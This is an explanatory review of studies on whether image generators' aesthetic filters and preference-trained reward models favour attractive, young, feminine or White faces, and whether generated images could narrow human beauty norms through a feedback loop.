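# Can AI image generators narrow human beauty norms? The evidence for a feedback loop

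## How image generators learn what looks good, and what a feedback loop would require

An image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's GPT Image, is a computer model that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many of these pictures show people, and a short prompt such as "a doctor" leaves nearly everything about the person open. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) points out that the generator fills in the age, skin tone, face shape and expression.

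Developers tune image generators on judgements of which picture looks better. If the judges favour attractive faces, generated people may end up better looking than real ones. The supposed feedback loop would form if viewers then came to expect such faces, and either the generated pictures or the viewers' altered taste influenced the next generator.

### Training on captioned images

Developers begin with a very large collection of images, each paired with a text, such as LAION-5B, an open dataset of 5.86 billion pairs. The non-profit LAION took the image links from archived web pages, along with the "alt text" that describes a picture for people who cannot see it (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026). Some developers now have another model write the captions. For *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team used GPT-4.1 to describe 800 million images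 in about 109 words each.

In training, developers blend each image with random noise, now commonly as (1 − t) × image + t × noise, where t lies between 0 and 1. Given the blend and the caption, the model learns to predict the difference between the noise and the image. Once it does this well, it can start from pure noise (t = 1) and use its predictions to move in small steps to a clean picture that fits a new caption.

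This objective does not reward beauty. The model learns whatever appears with words like "woman" or "doctor" in the collection, so a collection full of actors and fashion models would yield faces like theirs. Developers often introduce a first judgement of taste by running the images through an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how good each picture looks. LAION released subsets of its data by predicted score, with about 1.2 billion images at 4.5 or above and about 625,000 at 6.5 or above. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on data filtered this way. According to Taylor and colleagues, the ratings behind LAION's predictor came mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

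The practice continues. The *Lens* team discards every image that scores below 3 on a later predictor. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) began with about 5 billion raw images and kept about 0.6 billion after checks including resolution, blur, duplicates and unsafe content. Its developers use their aesthetic score to adjust the mix of training data, and they built the scorer from comparisons of image pairs made by people or other models.

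### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry rule

A generator trained this way often produces pictures that people find dull or flawed. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the training objective, which does not directly capture what people like, such as a harmonious composition or convincing texture. So developers collect preference data by recording which of several generated images a person chose or ranked higher. The instructions to raters vary considerably. One widely used dataset came from a web page that told visitors to "Click the image you personally prefer", while other projects asked raters to rank four images and mentioned fidelity or fit to the prompt (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*).

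Nobody can ask a human about each of the millions of pictures that a generator makes during tuning. A reward model stands in: it gives an image a score meant to predict human preference. (PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series are the public ones that researchers test most.) The usual way to get from votes to scores is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If image A has score r(A) and image B has score r(B), then

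chance that a person picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores the chance is one half, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows.

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of pictures that match in prompt, lighting and sharpness and differ only in the face, and they pick the more attractive face 60 times. The score gap that best fits those votes makes the formula equal 0.6, so the gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Scores of 1.00 and 1.41 fit as well as 7.00 and 7.41, because the formula uses only the difference. In practice, developers train a neural network on all the pairs at once and penalise it for giving a low probability to the choice a rater made. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) defines this penalty as the negative logarithm of that probability.

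*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the rule simplifies preference by treating it as depending on each image's own quality, with no interaction between the two. The rule also has no term for who is choosing. The 40 votes for the less attractive face might come from carelessness, or from a group of people who consistently like a different kind of face, but the fitted gap is 0.41 either way. This matters for the concern about narrowing norms because a minority taste appears in the score only as a smaller gap.

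Xu and colleagues tried pairwise comparisons but settled on having raters score single images from 1 to 5. They also trained a separate reward model for portraits, using ratings of facial attractiveness and the realism of skin and hair. Producing attractive faces is a stated aim of that pipeline, so the push towards them doesn't depend on an unnoticed bias.

### Preference tuning

Developers then use the reward model to train the generator, in repeated steps, to make images that score higher. At each step, the generator makes a group of pictures for the same prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts. The reward model scores the pictures, and the generator is updated to make pictures like the above-average ones more often and pictures like the below-average ones less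 often.

This step can amplify a mild preference among raters. In the example above, the less attractive face received 40 of 100 votes, but the reward model scores it lower every time, all else being equal, and tuning favours higher scores. Without constraints, a generator would come to produce the higher-scoring face much more often than the 60 per cent of votes it received. Developers limit this drift by penalising departures from the original model and mixing in other rewards, for instance for following the prompt. *WeLM-Image* has a "visual naturalness" reward that checks for plastic or over-smoothed textures. The extent of the drift in a real system therefore has to be measured.

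*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses of reward models: filtering datasets, adjusting the random noise from which a picture starts, selecting the best of several finished pictures, and evaluating whole generators. Adjusting the noise steers the output without changing the generator's weights (its internal numbers). Here, "preference tuning" covers that kind of steering as well as further training.

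The reward sometimes depends on another model's judgments rather than directly on human votes. For *Lens*, the model GPT-4.1-mini scored pictures against written criteria. *Z-Image* (2025) used a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to propose preference pairs that people then checked. Human raters' preference for attractive faces would influence such generators only to the extent that the judging model's choices reflect it or the checkers approve pairs that do.

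### What a changed beauty norm would be

A beauty norm is the set of looks that people in a group treat as attractive and expect of themselves and others. Alvero and colleagues treat beauty as a judgement based on social standards, not a property of the face. On this view, an attractiveness rating measures the rater's standard.

Writers often confuse three changes: a higher average attractiveness in generated faces, less variety among them, and a changed ideal in viewers' minds. If a generator's faces rise from an average of 4 to 5 on a seven-point attractiveness scale but still differ as much as before in age, colouring and features, the average has risen with no loss of variety. Another generator might start producing near-identical faces that still rate 4, losing variety without changing the average. An audit of the pictures can detect both changes, but it can't establish whether viewers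 now hold a different ideal. A changed ideal is also not necessarily narrower, since a fashion for full lips can replace a fashion for thin ones. A norm narrows when people accept a smaller range of looks as attractive, or expect more people to conform to the same few looks.

Researchers report such differences in rating points or in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around their average. The attractiveness gap is how much more attractive raters find generated faces than photographs of real people. If the gap is one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1) and ratings follow a bell curve, the average generated face rates above about 84 per cent of the photographs. At d = 0.2, it rates above about 58 per cent.

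### Five links

The supposed loop is a chain of five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Raters favour attractive faces when they judge pictures. Psychologists call the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities the halo effect, and it may extend to pictures, so that an image seems sharper or better made because the person in it is good-looking. Support would come from raters who rank the more attractive face higher even though the technical quality is equal. If the preference vanished once quality was matched, the link would fail.

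2. Reward models learn this tendency. The cleanest test is to edit a face so that only its attractiveness changes, and then compare the scores. Scores that stay flat, or that follow sharpness and lighting instead, would count against the claim.

3. Tuned generators produce more such faces. What matters is the same generator before and after tuning, on prompts that do not mention looks. An audit of a finished product can reveal an attractiveness gap but cannot trace it to tuning, because the training images and the filters may have caused it too. If faces came out equally attractive with and without tuning, this link would be broken, however large the gap to photographs.

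4. Exposure changes viewers. One obstacle is the contrast effect: people judge a face less attractive just after they have seen more attractive ones. That can happen without any lasting change of ideal, and a test given minutes after the pictures cannot tell the two apart. Better evidence would be an experiment that assigned people at random to see generated or ordinary faces and found, weeks later, that the groups differed in which looks they called attractive or expected of others. Repeated failures to find a difference, in studies large enough to detect a small one, would tell against the link.

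5. The images, or the changed taste, return to training. Records of what enters training sets and preference data bear on this directly. The link fails if developers keep generated pictures out, or let in too few to matter, and if the people who supply new votes judge much as earlier voters did.

### Two ways back into the models

The return can happen by two very different routes. On the training-data route, someone posts a generated image, a later developer collects it from the web, and the next generator learns from it. Viewers' taste need not change. The *Lens* team, for example, lists public synthetic data among its sources. Repeatedly training models on their own outputs is known to risk model collapse, in which rare cases disappear first, followed by general variety or quality. When people curate generated images, choosing which to keep, post or reuse, they can also tilt the training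 data towards the looks they like.

In a feedback loop through preference data, viewers whose taste has shifted would supply the next round of votes, and the next reward model would score images by the new taste. No generated image would have to enter a training set of captioned pictures. Ban and colleagues trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare pictures from competing generators. The votes were cast from April 2025 to June 2026 and covered the output of more than 100 generators. The team then used the reward model to tune two more, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, so votes on today's pictures do shape later models. A raw vote log could hardly show whether the pictures voters had seen changed their taste, because the generators on offer changed over the same months. Showing old pairs of pictures to new voters would be a fairer test.

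The distinction also applies outside image generation. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) sorts the loops around automated decision systems into five kinds. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on that scheme to separate systems that retrain on their own selections from users who change their preferences in response to suggestions. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, combine both in one mathematical model. In each round, users pick their favourites from the generator's output, the next generator trains on those picks, and the users' taste drifts towards what the generator now makes. The drift is an assumption, so the model can show its consequences but not that real viewers behave this way.

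If the first four links held and the fifth did not, generators could still change beauty norms, but the influence would run only one way, as a magazine's might. Even a closed loop may be weak. In an invented example, generated faces become one unit more attractive, viewers' standards rise by 0.2 units in response, and each unit of change in those standards raises the attractiveness of the next generator's faces by 0.5 units. The first pass round the loop then adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 units, the next adds 0.01, and the total settles near 1.11. The loop therefore adds only about 11% to the original change, whereas a product close to 1 would amplify it greatly. Mixing reference data, such as fresh photographs, into each round of training would tend to lower the product when the feedback runs through training data, but would do less against a shift in taste that arrives through the votes.

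## Experiments on what raters and reward models favour in a face

Reward models learn from votes, so any preference for attractive faces would have to come from the voters. The public preference datasets came from quite different groups of people.

### Who voted, and on what question

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app where visitors typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the visitor changed the prompt. Visitors came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and were neither paid nor trained. When the paper was written, 6,394 of them had supplied 968,965 rankings. PickScore is the reward model trained on this data. *FestDPO* (2026), a method for tuning generators that need only a few steps per picture, still uses the dataset's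 second version, which has 851,293 pairs.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023, *Human Preference Score v2*) hired 57 contractors, 50 of them under 35, for HPD v2, the dataset used to train the HPSv2 reward model. They instructed the contractors in writing to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" and to put a more appealing, cleaner image above one that fitted the prompt better.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had between 9 and 19 people judge each pair of images on aesthetics, fit to the prompt and overall coherence. Applicants first had to match the verdicts of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Of the pairs judged this way, only those with very high agreement were used for training. Both filters reduce careless voting, but they also exclude people with unusual taste and pairs on which tastes differ, which is a drawback if the concern is narrowing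 norms.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used annotators from a professional annotation company to create ImageRewardDB. The annotators scored every image from 1 to 7 for fit to the prompt, fidelity and overall quality, and ticked boxes for faults such as blur or a deformed body. They then ranked the images, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted their scores. "Fidelity" mostly meant depicting things correctly, such as giving a unicorn one horn.

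None of these teams asked how attractive the people in the pictures were, so we can't tell from the votes alone whether a pretty face helped an image win.

### Ranking faces that people believed were generated

For a small experiment, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and kept 47 after removing withdrawn and incomplete responses. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated the faces from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

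The main analysis leaves out the generated faces and compares only the two real photographs in each set. A generated face may have faults such as smeared teeth or misshapen irises. If the faces with these faults also look less attractive, a rater who picks the cleaner picture will seem to be picking the more attractive person. Real photographs have no generator faults, so comparing them removes this confounder. For each set, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the photograph the participant ranked lower from that of the one ranked higher, then averaged these differences for each participant. If attractiveness had nothing to do with the rankings, the 47 averages should scatter around zero.

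They were mostly above it. The p-value was 0.0006 under the aesthetic instruction, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about six times in 10,000, and 0.0018 under the fidelity instruction. So people told to judge only image quality still tended to favour the faces they found attractive, which is consistent with a halo effect.

The attractiveness gap between favoured and unfavoured photographs was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test was one-sided, checking only whether the aesthetic instruction had the larger effect. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value to 0.056, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Participants who took longer over the survey seemed to show less bias, but that trend was not statistically significant.

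Celebrity portraits are an odd choice for such a study, since participants may recognise the people and like them for reasons other than their looks. But participants did not rank faces rated as familiar significantly higher, which eases this concern somewhat. They did rank trustworthy-looking faces higher, though the evidence was weaker than for attractiveness.

A harder problem is that real photographs also vary in quality. Mannering and colleagues checked that none of the photographs they used carried the collection's "blurry" label. But good lighting, make-up and retouching improve both the picture and the person's looks, so participants who favoured good photographs could produce the same result as participants who favoured attractive faces. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have given higher ratings to faces they had just ranked first. A cleaner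 test would show two versions of one photograph that differ only in the face, and have other people rate the attractiveness.

In a 2025 experiment that Mannering and colleagues drew on, Makowski and colleagues briefly showed people real faces and misled them into thinking that some were artificial. The more attractive a face was, the more often people took it for real.

### What such votes could do to a leaderboard

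The website Arena turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, a system that also ranks chess players. It is the Bradley-Terry rule on another scale:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400))

Mannering and colleagues used their participants' choices to simulate a contest between less attractive real photographs, which averaged 34.1 out of 100 for attractiveness, and more attractive generated faces, which averaged 67.9. Both sides started with a rating of 1500. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces finished with an average rating of 1561.9 and the photographs with 1438.1. By the rating formula, that lead of about 124 points corresponds to the generated faces winning about 67 per cent of the time.

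In the reverse comparison, the photographs were more attractive (63.5) than the generated faces (53.7), but they led by only about 12 points, a win rate just under 52 per cent. Under the fidelity instruction, the generated faces led by about three points.

The attractiveness gap was 33.8 points in one contest and 9.8 in the other, so the two are not symmetrical. A straight line through the two results gives roughly three Elo points for each point of attractiveness, plus a lead of about 19 Elo points for the generated faces when attractiveness is equal. Two results are too few to test whether the relationship is linear, but they suggest that the generated faces were at no disadvantage in quality, which makes the 124-point lead a little less surprising.

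The published margins of error, about 0.6 points, reflect only the random order of the simulated matches and leave out the much larger uncertainty from having only 47 participants. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a constructed example of what could go wrong, not an estimate of the error in any existing leaderboard, where many prompts do not call for a face.

### Editing one facial attribute at a time

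Mannering and colleagues tested whether reward models learn the same preferences. They took 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ and used an image-editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time. They edited all 40 attributes labelled in the collection, including "attractive", "young", "chubby" and "wearing hat". They produced 16,000 images, using four random edit strengths per attribute for each portrait. Every reward model then scored each image against the caption "a photo of a face".

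A correlation (r) of 1 would mean that the score rose in an exact straight line as the edit got stronger, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Model | r with "attractive" | Place among the 40 | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
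| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
| CLIP | not in top five | – | heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | not in top five | – | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |

The last two rows are controls that were not trained on pairwise human preferences. CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, was the starting point for PickScore and HPSv2. Attractiveness is not among CLIP's five strongest correlations, but it is the strongest in models made by training CLIP on human votes. This is fairly good evidence that the preference training moved it to first place. Kirstain and colleagues had already noticed a similar general pattern, in which PickScore often chose a more pleasing image than CLIP did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less well.

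The right-hand column is the most relevant to narrowing. Different teams collected the votes in different ways, but several of the models trained on those votes score oval faces higher and chubby faces lower. Tuning a generator on any of these models would push its output in much the same direction.

The caption "a photo of a face" might leave a reward model with nothing to judge except looks. When the researchers instead used a description that a language model had written for each image, the correlation with attractiveness usually shrank but did not vanish. It disappeared only for ImageReward.

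The edits are the weak point. The editing model learned what "attractive" means from labelled photographs, so increasing that attribute may make a face younger or smooth its skin. The model may also produce cleaner images when editing in one direction than in the other. Mannering and colleagues accept that the edits can't show that attractiveness alone drives the scores.

### Real photographs, newer generators and disputed labels

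The researchers also scored unedited photographs, which avoid the editing problem. They used HPSv3 because, they said, the other preference models had trained only on generated images. (That is not quite right for the HPS family. Wu and colleagues included about 28,000 real photographs in HPD v2, although HPSv2.1 learned from a later version that its developers never released.) HPSv3's scores correlated with attractiveness labels at r = 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a separate set of faces rated for beauty from 1 to 5.

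The "attractive" label accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in HPSv3's portrait scores (the square of the correlation), but it predicted the score better than any other label. In a regression that discards weak predictors as a penalty rises, "attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest label, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25.

Editing keeps the rest of the photograph nearly constant but may introduce flaws. Unedited photographs avoid those flaws but differ in lighting, pose and styling, so a positive result with both kinds of image is more convincing than a positive result with only one.

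Both rely on labels that some people would dispute. CelebA-HQ labels each face as either attractive or not attractive, and Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that such labels record the judgements of particular annotators. The correlations therefore measure how closely the tastes of the people who supplied preference votes match those of the people who labelled the faces. That may be the more relevant measure for the concern about norms, because if two unrelated groups agree on which faces look good, a reward model will pass on their shared standard.

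The relationship is weaker in conditions closer to ordinary use. The researchers generated 50,000 images with five generators, from Stable Diffusion v1.5 to the much newer FLUX.2, using prompts that described a face in detail but not its attractiveness. Another model then estimated how attractive each face was. Across four reward models, the correlations between reward score and estimated attractiveness ran from 0.07 to 0.35, and for FLUX.2 none exceeded 0.19. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because the model that estimated attractiveness agreed with CelebA's labels only 81 per cent of the time, and such errors weaken a correlation. The correlation can also be weaker if a generator already makes nearly everyone good-looking, because the faces then vary little in attractiveness.

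A simple correction removed most of the remaining preference. In practice, it subtracts a multiple of the estimated attractiveness from each score. The multiple is chosen so that the scores contain as little information as possible about attractiveness while changing as little as possible overall. The remaining correlations ranged from about −0.01 to 0.11. Developers could easily apply this correction, but the corrected scores would inherit any biases in the attractiveness estimator.

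### Why ImageReward may differ

Mannering and colleagues suspect that ImageReward is less affected because of how its team collected the votes. Its annotators had instructions that stressed accuracy over personal taste, and they had to score each image and look for faults before ranking the images. The user study gives this some support, since the fidelity wording produced a smaller effect than the aesthetic wording.

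However, the instructions that Xu, Liu and colleagues published give the top fidelity score to pictures that have no errors and are "beautiful and coordinated". Visible errors in the images may have mattered more than the instructions. Annotators found body problems, such as deformed limbs, in about 21 per cent of the images, most often in those of people and in artworks. When one picture has an error like this, the face is unlikely to decide the ranking.

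ImageReward also starts from BLIP, a different image-and-text model from CLIP, so the cause could be technical. HPSv3 is a partial counterexample, because it does not start from CLIP either and "attractive" still comes first, but this doesn't rule out an effect specific to BLIP. There are only five preference models, and they differ in their raters, images, instructions and starting point all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. To test the effect of the instructions, someone would need to collect votes on the same images under both sets and train the same model on each set of votes. ImageReward is also not neutral about faces, despite its weak link with attractiveness, because its scores differ by race.

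### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

The aesthetic predictor that LAION used to filter its images affects generators at an earlier stage, and much less care went into the votes behind it. Taylor and colleagues reconstructed its history from code repositories, a blog post and an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it alone and made some design choices by looking at the results and following what he called his subjective taste.

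The predictor learned from three sets of ratings. The largest has about 255,000 photographs from an English-language photography contest site, with roughly 210 votes each, gathered between 2002 and 2012. Another has about 146,000 generated images. Its 294 raters were AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active cast 87 per cent of the votes. For the smallest, 18 volunteers rated about 27,000 images, many of them logos. Most images in the two newer sets have only one rater. The contest votes would have shown where photographers disagreed, but the predictor trained on averages, which don't show that disagreement.

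Taylor and colleagues examined the captions of images that the predictor scored at 6.5 or above, a common threshold for high quality. Images with captions mentioning women passed this threshold more often than expected by chance, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Among the captions of images that passed, 15,706 contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" and 9 contained "transgender". Images with captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were more likely to pass than those with captions mentioning Jews or Muslims.

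The predictor favours conventional art. It gave a score of 6.5 or more to only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's African, Islamic or Egyptian collections. Among paintings on the website WikiArt, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, reached that threshold, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Realistic portraits scored high and abstract paintings scored low.

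Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the facial attributes that raised the score, though a strong preference for attractive faces would be no surprise given that history. This finding is compatible with the caption audit. The editing experiment tested how the score changes when one face changes and the rest of the picture stays roughly the same, while the audit examined which pictures pass the filter. Pictures of women might do well in the audit because more of them are polished portraits or fashion shots.

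The predictor's five strongest correlations include positive ones with earrings and arched eyebrows and a negative one with a moustache. These hint at a preference for feminine-looking faces, which would fit the caption audit, but not for attractive faces as such. However, Kirstain and colleagues found that the predictor did no better than random guessing at anticipating people's choices on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs.

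If this reading is right, the filter mainly changes who appears in the training images, and the stronger push towards attractive faces comes later, from preference votes. The choice of reward model would then matter more than the choice of filter, at least for attractiveness.

### Race and gender in matched images

A beauty norm also covers skin colour and features that people associate with race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested reward models on matched sets of images, in which the same kind of face or scene appears with people of different races and genders. They fitted this equation to the scores, separately for each model, image set and prompt:

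score = baseline + race effect + gender effect + effect of the combination

If a model's scores depended only on image quality, the last three terms would be close to zero, but often they weren't. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest. The order held even when the prompt described the person as "dishonest" or "emotional", so it does not depend on the models linking White faces with good qualities. By contrast, VQAScore, which scores an image by asking another model whether it matches the text, ranked images of White people first for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

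ImageReward gave Asian faces a low score, and its strongest correlation in the editing experiment was between narrow eyes and lower scores. The two results could share a cause, but neither study tested this.

Gender differences were largest when the prompt named an occupation. The models tended to score men higher in jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and women higher in jobs held mostly by women, but men still scored higher in a substantial number of mainly female occupations. The effect weakened when the pictures included a uniform or a workplace, so a reward model seems to rely more on a person's gender when there are few other cues.

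Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the matched images can also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. The results are mostly ranks, so a consistent order can reflect small differences in score.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) first examined human votes on pairs of images showing a man and a woman doing the same activity. In HPD v2, voters leaned towards the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they leaned towards the woman for 11 of 18, a split that chance would often produce.

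They then had reward models score generated pictures of people doing everyday things such as baking or reading. HPSv2.0 scored men about 0.6 standard deviations higher than women on average, while its successor, HPSv2.1, and PickScore both slightly favoured women. Differences by ethnicity were small. HPSv2.0 placed White people a little below an equal share, whereas Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS put them first.

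Both studies find that reward models respond to who is in the picture, but they differ on whom the models favour, which may be because they used different pictures and prompts. The preference for attractive faces looks more consistent, since it turned up in four preference models from different teams and, for HPSv3, in two sets of real photographs. But all of those tests come from a single paper, and no other group has repeated them.

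## Experiments that tune generators on those scores

Even if a reward model scores attractive faces higher, tuning a generator on those scores might not change the faces much, because its scores could rise through sharper detail or better lighting instead. Several teams have therefore tuned generators to score higher and compared the pictures before and after.

### Changing the weights or the starting noise

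One way to tune a generator on these scores is to change its weights. The generator makes a picture through a long chain of calculations, and the reward model adds more calculations that turn the picture into a single score. The tuning methods AlignProp and DRaFT work backwards through this chain to find how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjust the weights to raise it. The new weights affect every picture the generator makes afterwards.

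ReNO, a method for generators that need only one step per picture, leaves the weights alone and improves the random noise from which a single picture starts. As Abdel Magid and colleagues describe it, each round of the search follows this rule:

new noise = old noise + η × gradient of (K + λ × score)

The gradient is the direction that raises the quantity in brackets fastest, and η sets the size of the step. K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, and λ sets the weight of the reward. With a negative λ, the same procedure lowers the score.

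Either kind of experiment can show cause and effect, because the researchers decide what changes. A correlation between score and attractiveness could come from something else, such as the lighting. In a tuning experiment, the generator and prompts stay the same, as does the starting noise in some cases, so a systematic change in the faces must come from the optimisation. The experiment doesn't show which part of the score was responsible, since a reward for clean eyes and smooth skin could make faces more attractive as a side effect. Optimisation might also change the faces whatever the reward, so the most convincing experiments swap or reverse the reward.

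### Faces before and after tuning

Mannering and colleagues changed the weights of two generators. They used AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose generator from 2022, on HPSv2.1 scores, and DRaFT to tune a small model that makes only faces on PickScore. Each run lasted three epochs, or passes through the training material. After every epoch, they generated 5,000 pictures, and a separate model estimated each face's attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1.

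Average attractiveness rose over the three epochs in both runs. The runs used different generators, reward models and tuning methods, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

The spread of the attractiveness estimates also fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the faces became more alike. The scale stops at 1, so the estimates can differ less as their average approaches that limit. Two faces that people would rate quite differently could both get 0.97. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that this saturation explains part of the fall.

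They therefore looked at who appeared in the pictures. They generated 1,000 faces with the face model before tuning and 1,000 after, using the same random starting points, and had a classifier estimate each person's age, gender and race. Tuning made the faces younger and more feminine, and it often turned faces labelled non-White into ones labelled White. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025), which introduces another tuning method, reports a similar problem. Its developers trained on Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's votes, and they warn in their limitations section that neutral prompts can produce overly feminised people.

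These changes make the rise in attractiveness harder to interpret. The estimator learned from labelled photographs of celebrities and other faces. If the labellers called young women attractive more often than older men, part of the rise could reflect a change in who appears in the pictures. Tuning also removed visible faults, which could raise the estimates. No human raters checked how attractive the tuned faces were.

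### Asking for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues also gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO to raise each picture's HPSv2.1 score. They optimised 5,000 pictures per generator, with 20 steps per picture.

The generator PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, producing images with an average estimated attractiveness of 0.15. After the 20 steps, the average was 0.87. SDXL-Turbo followed the prompt less well at first, with an average of 0.49, and finished at 0.69.

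HPSv2.1 is meant to score both how well a picture fits its prompt and how appealing it is. Yet PixArt-α's average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while its pictures became less like what the prompt described. This is strong evidence that optimising for HPSv2.1 can override an explicit instruction about looks. The standard deviation of the attractiveness estimates hardly changed (0.14 before and 0.13 after), so the result isn't evidence of less variety.

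A smaller run on PixArt-α compared prompts for an unattractive face, a face, and an attractive face, with 100 pictures for each. Attractiveness rose under all three. The classifier's gender label changed from male to female for 61 of the 300 faces and from female to male for 3. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face White before and after, so this run couldn't show any change in race.

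### Race and sexualised images

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether raising an image's reward score changes the apparent race or gender of the person in it. A prompt such as "photo of a doctor" seldom produces much racial variety, so they first searched for starting noise that would make this neutral prompt produce, say, a Black female doctor. They tried this for 15 occupations, two genders and four racial groups. They then used ReNO to raise the reward score and classified each face by which group of portraits in the Chicago Face Database it most resembled. The people in those portraits had stated their own race and gender.

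After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward as the reward, the classifier labelled more than 80 per cent of the images of Black people as White. Across all the non-White groups, the share of images whose label changed to White was 89.2 per cent for HPS, 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Images of White people overwhelmingly kept that label.

The researchers also reversed the reward, to check whether the optimisation had simply disturbed a carefully chosen starting point and let the generator return to its usual output. When they lowered the score, the non-White images mostly remained non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more images of other groups changed to show Black people. If the disturbance were unrelated to the reward, the results should not have depended so much on whether the score was raised or lowered. The result also fits the earlier finding that both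 models score matched images of White people highest.

The classifier and HPS are both based on CLIP, so some of the change could be in features that CLIP detects but people would barely notice. The researchers show examples of obvious changes, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the change.

ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness of the five preference models in the face-editing test, but it is among the worst in the tuning experiments. Tuning on its scores also changed more than 39 per cent of the images labelled female into images labelled male. A developer who chose ImageReward to avoid favouring attractive faces could therefore end up with a generator that strongly favours White and male faces.

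In a separate experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested for sexualised content. Their prompts asked for full-body photos of men and women from six racial or ethnic groups, often doing ordinary things such as eating a pizza or holding a book. One classifier flagged sexual content, and another measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, not counting the face.

PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. The prompts were not sexual, so the generator was adding content that raised the score without making the picture fit the prompt better. PickScore's voters chose whichever picture they personally preferred, which may explain this, but the experiment did not test the cause.

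### Reversing the preference in video generators

Cai and colleagues built reward models with opposite preferences and tuned a video generator on scores for individual frames. Their prompts described a "person" of a stated ethnicity doing one of 42 everyday activities, without mentioning gender. Three vision-language models then classified the people in the resulting videos.

They first tuned the generator on existing reward models. Then they trained two of their own on 2.94 million pairs of images that showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In one version of the data the man always won, and in the other the woman did. (Both versions also included some ordinary preference pairs.) The researchers reported the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total, which converts to these percentages:

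| Reward used for tuning | Men among the people shown |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 61% |
| PickScore | 69% |
| Purpose-built, man always wins | 98% |
| Purpose-built, woman always wins | 65% |

The last two rows give the best causal evidence in this group of studies. The reward models differed only in which gender the labels favoured, and the generator's output shifted toward that gender. The three existing reward models also shifted its output in the direction their scores predicted.

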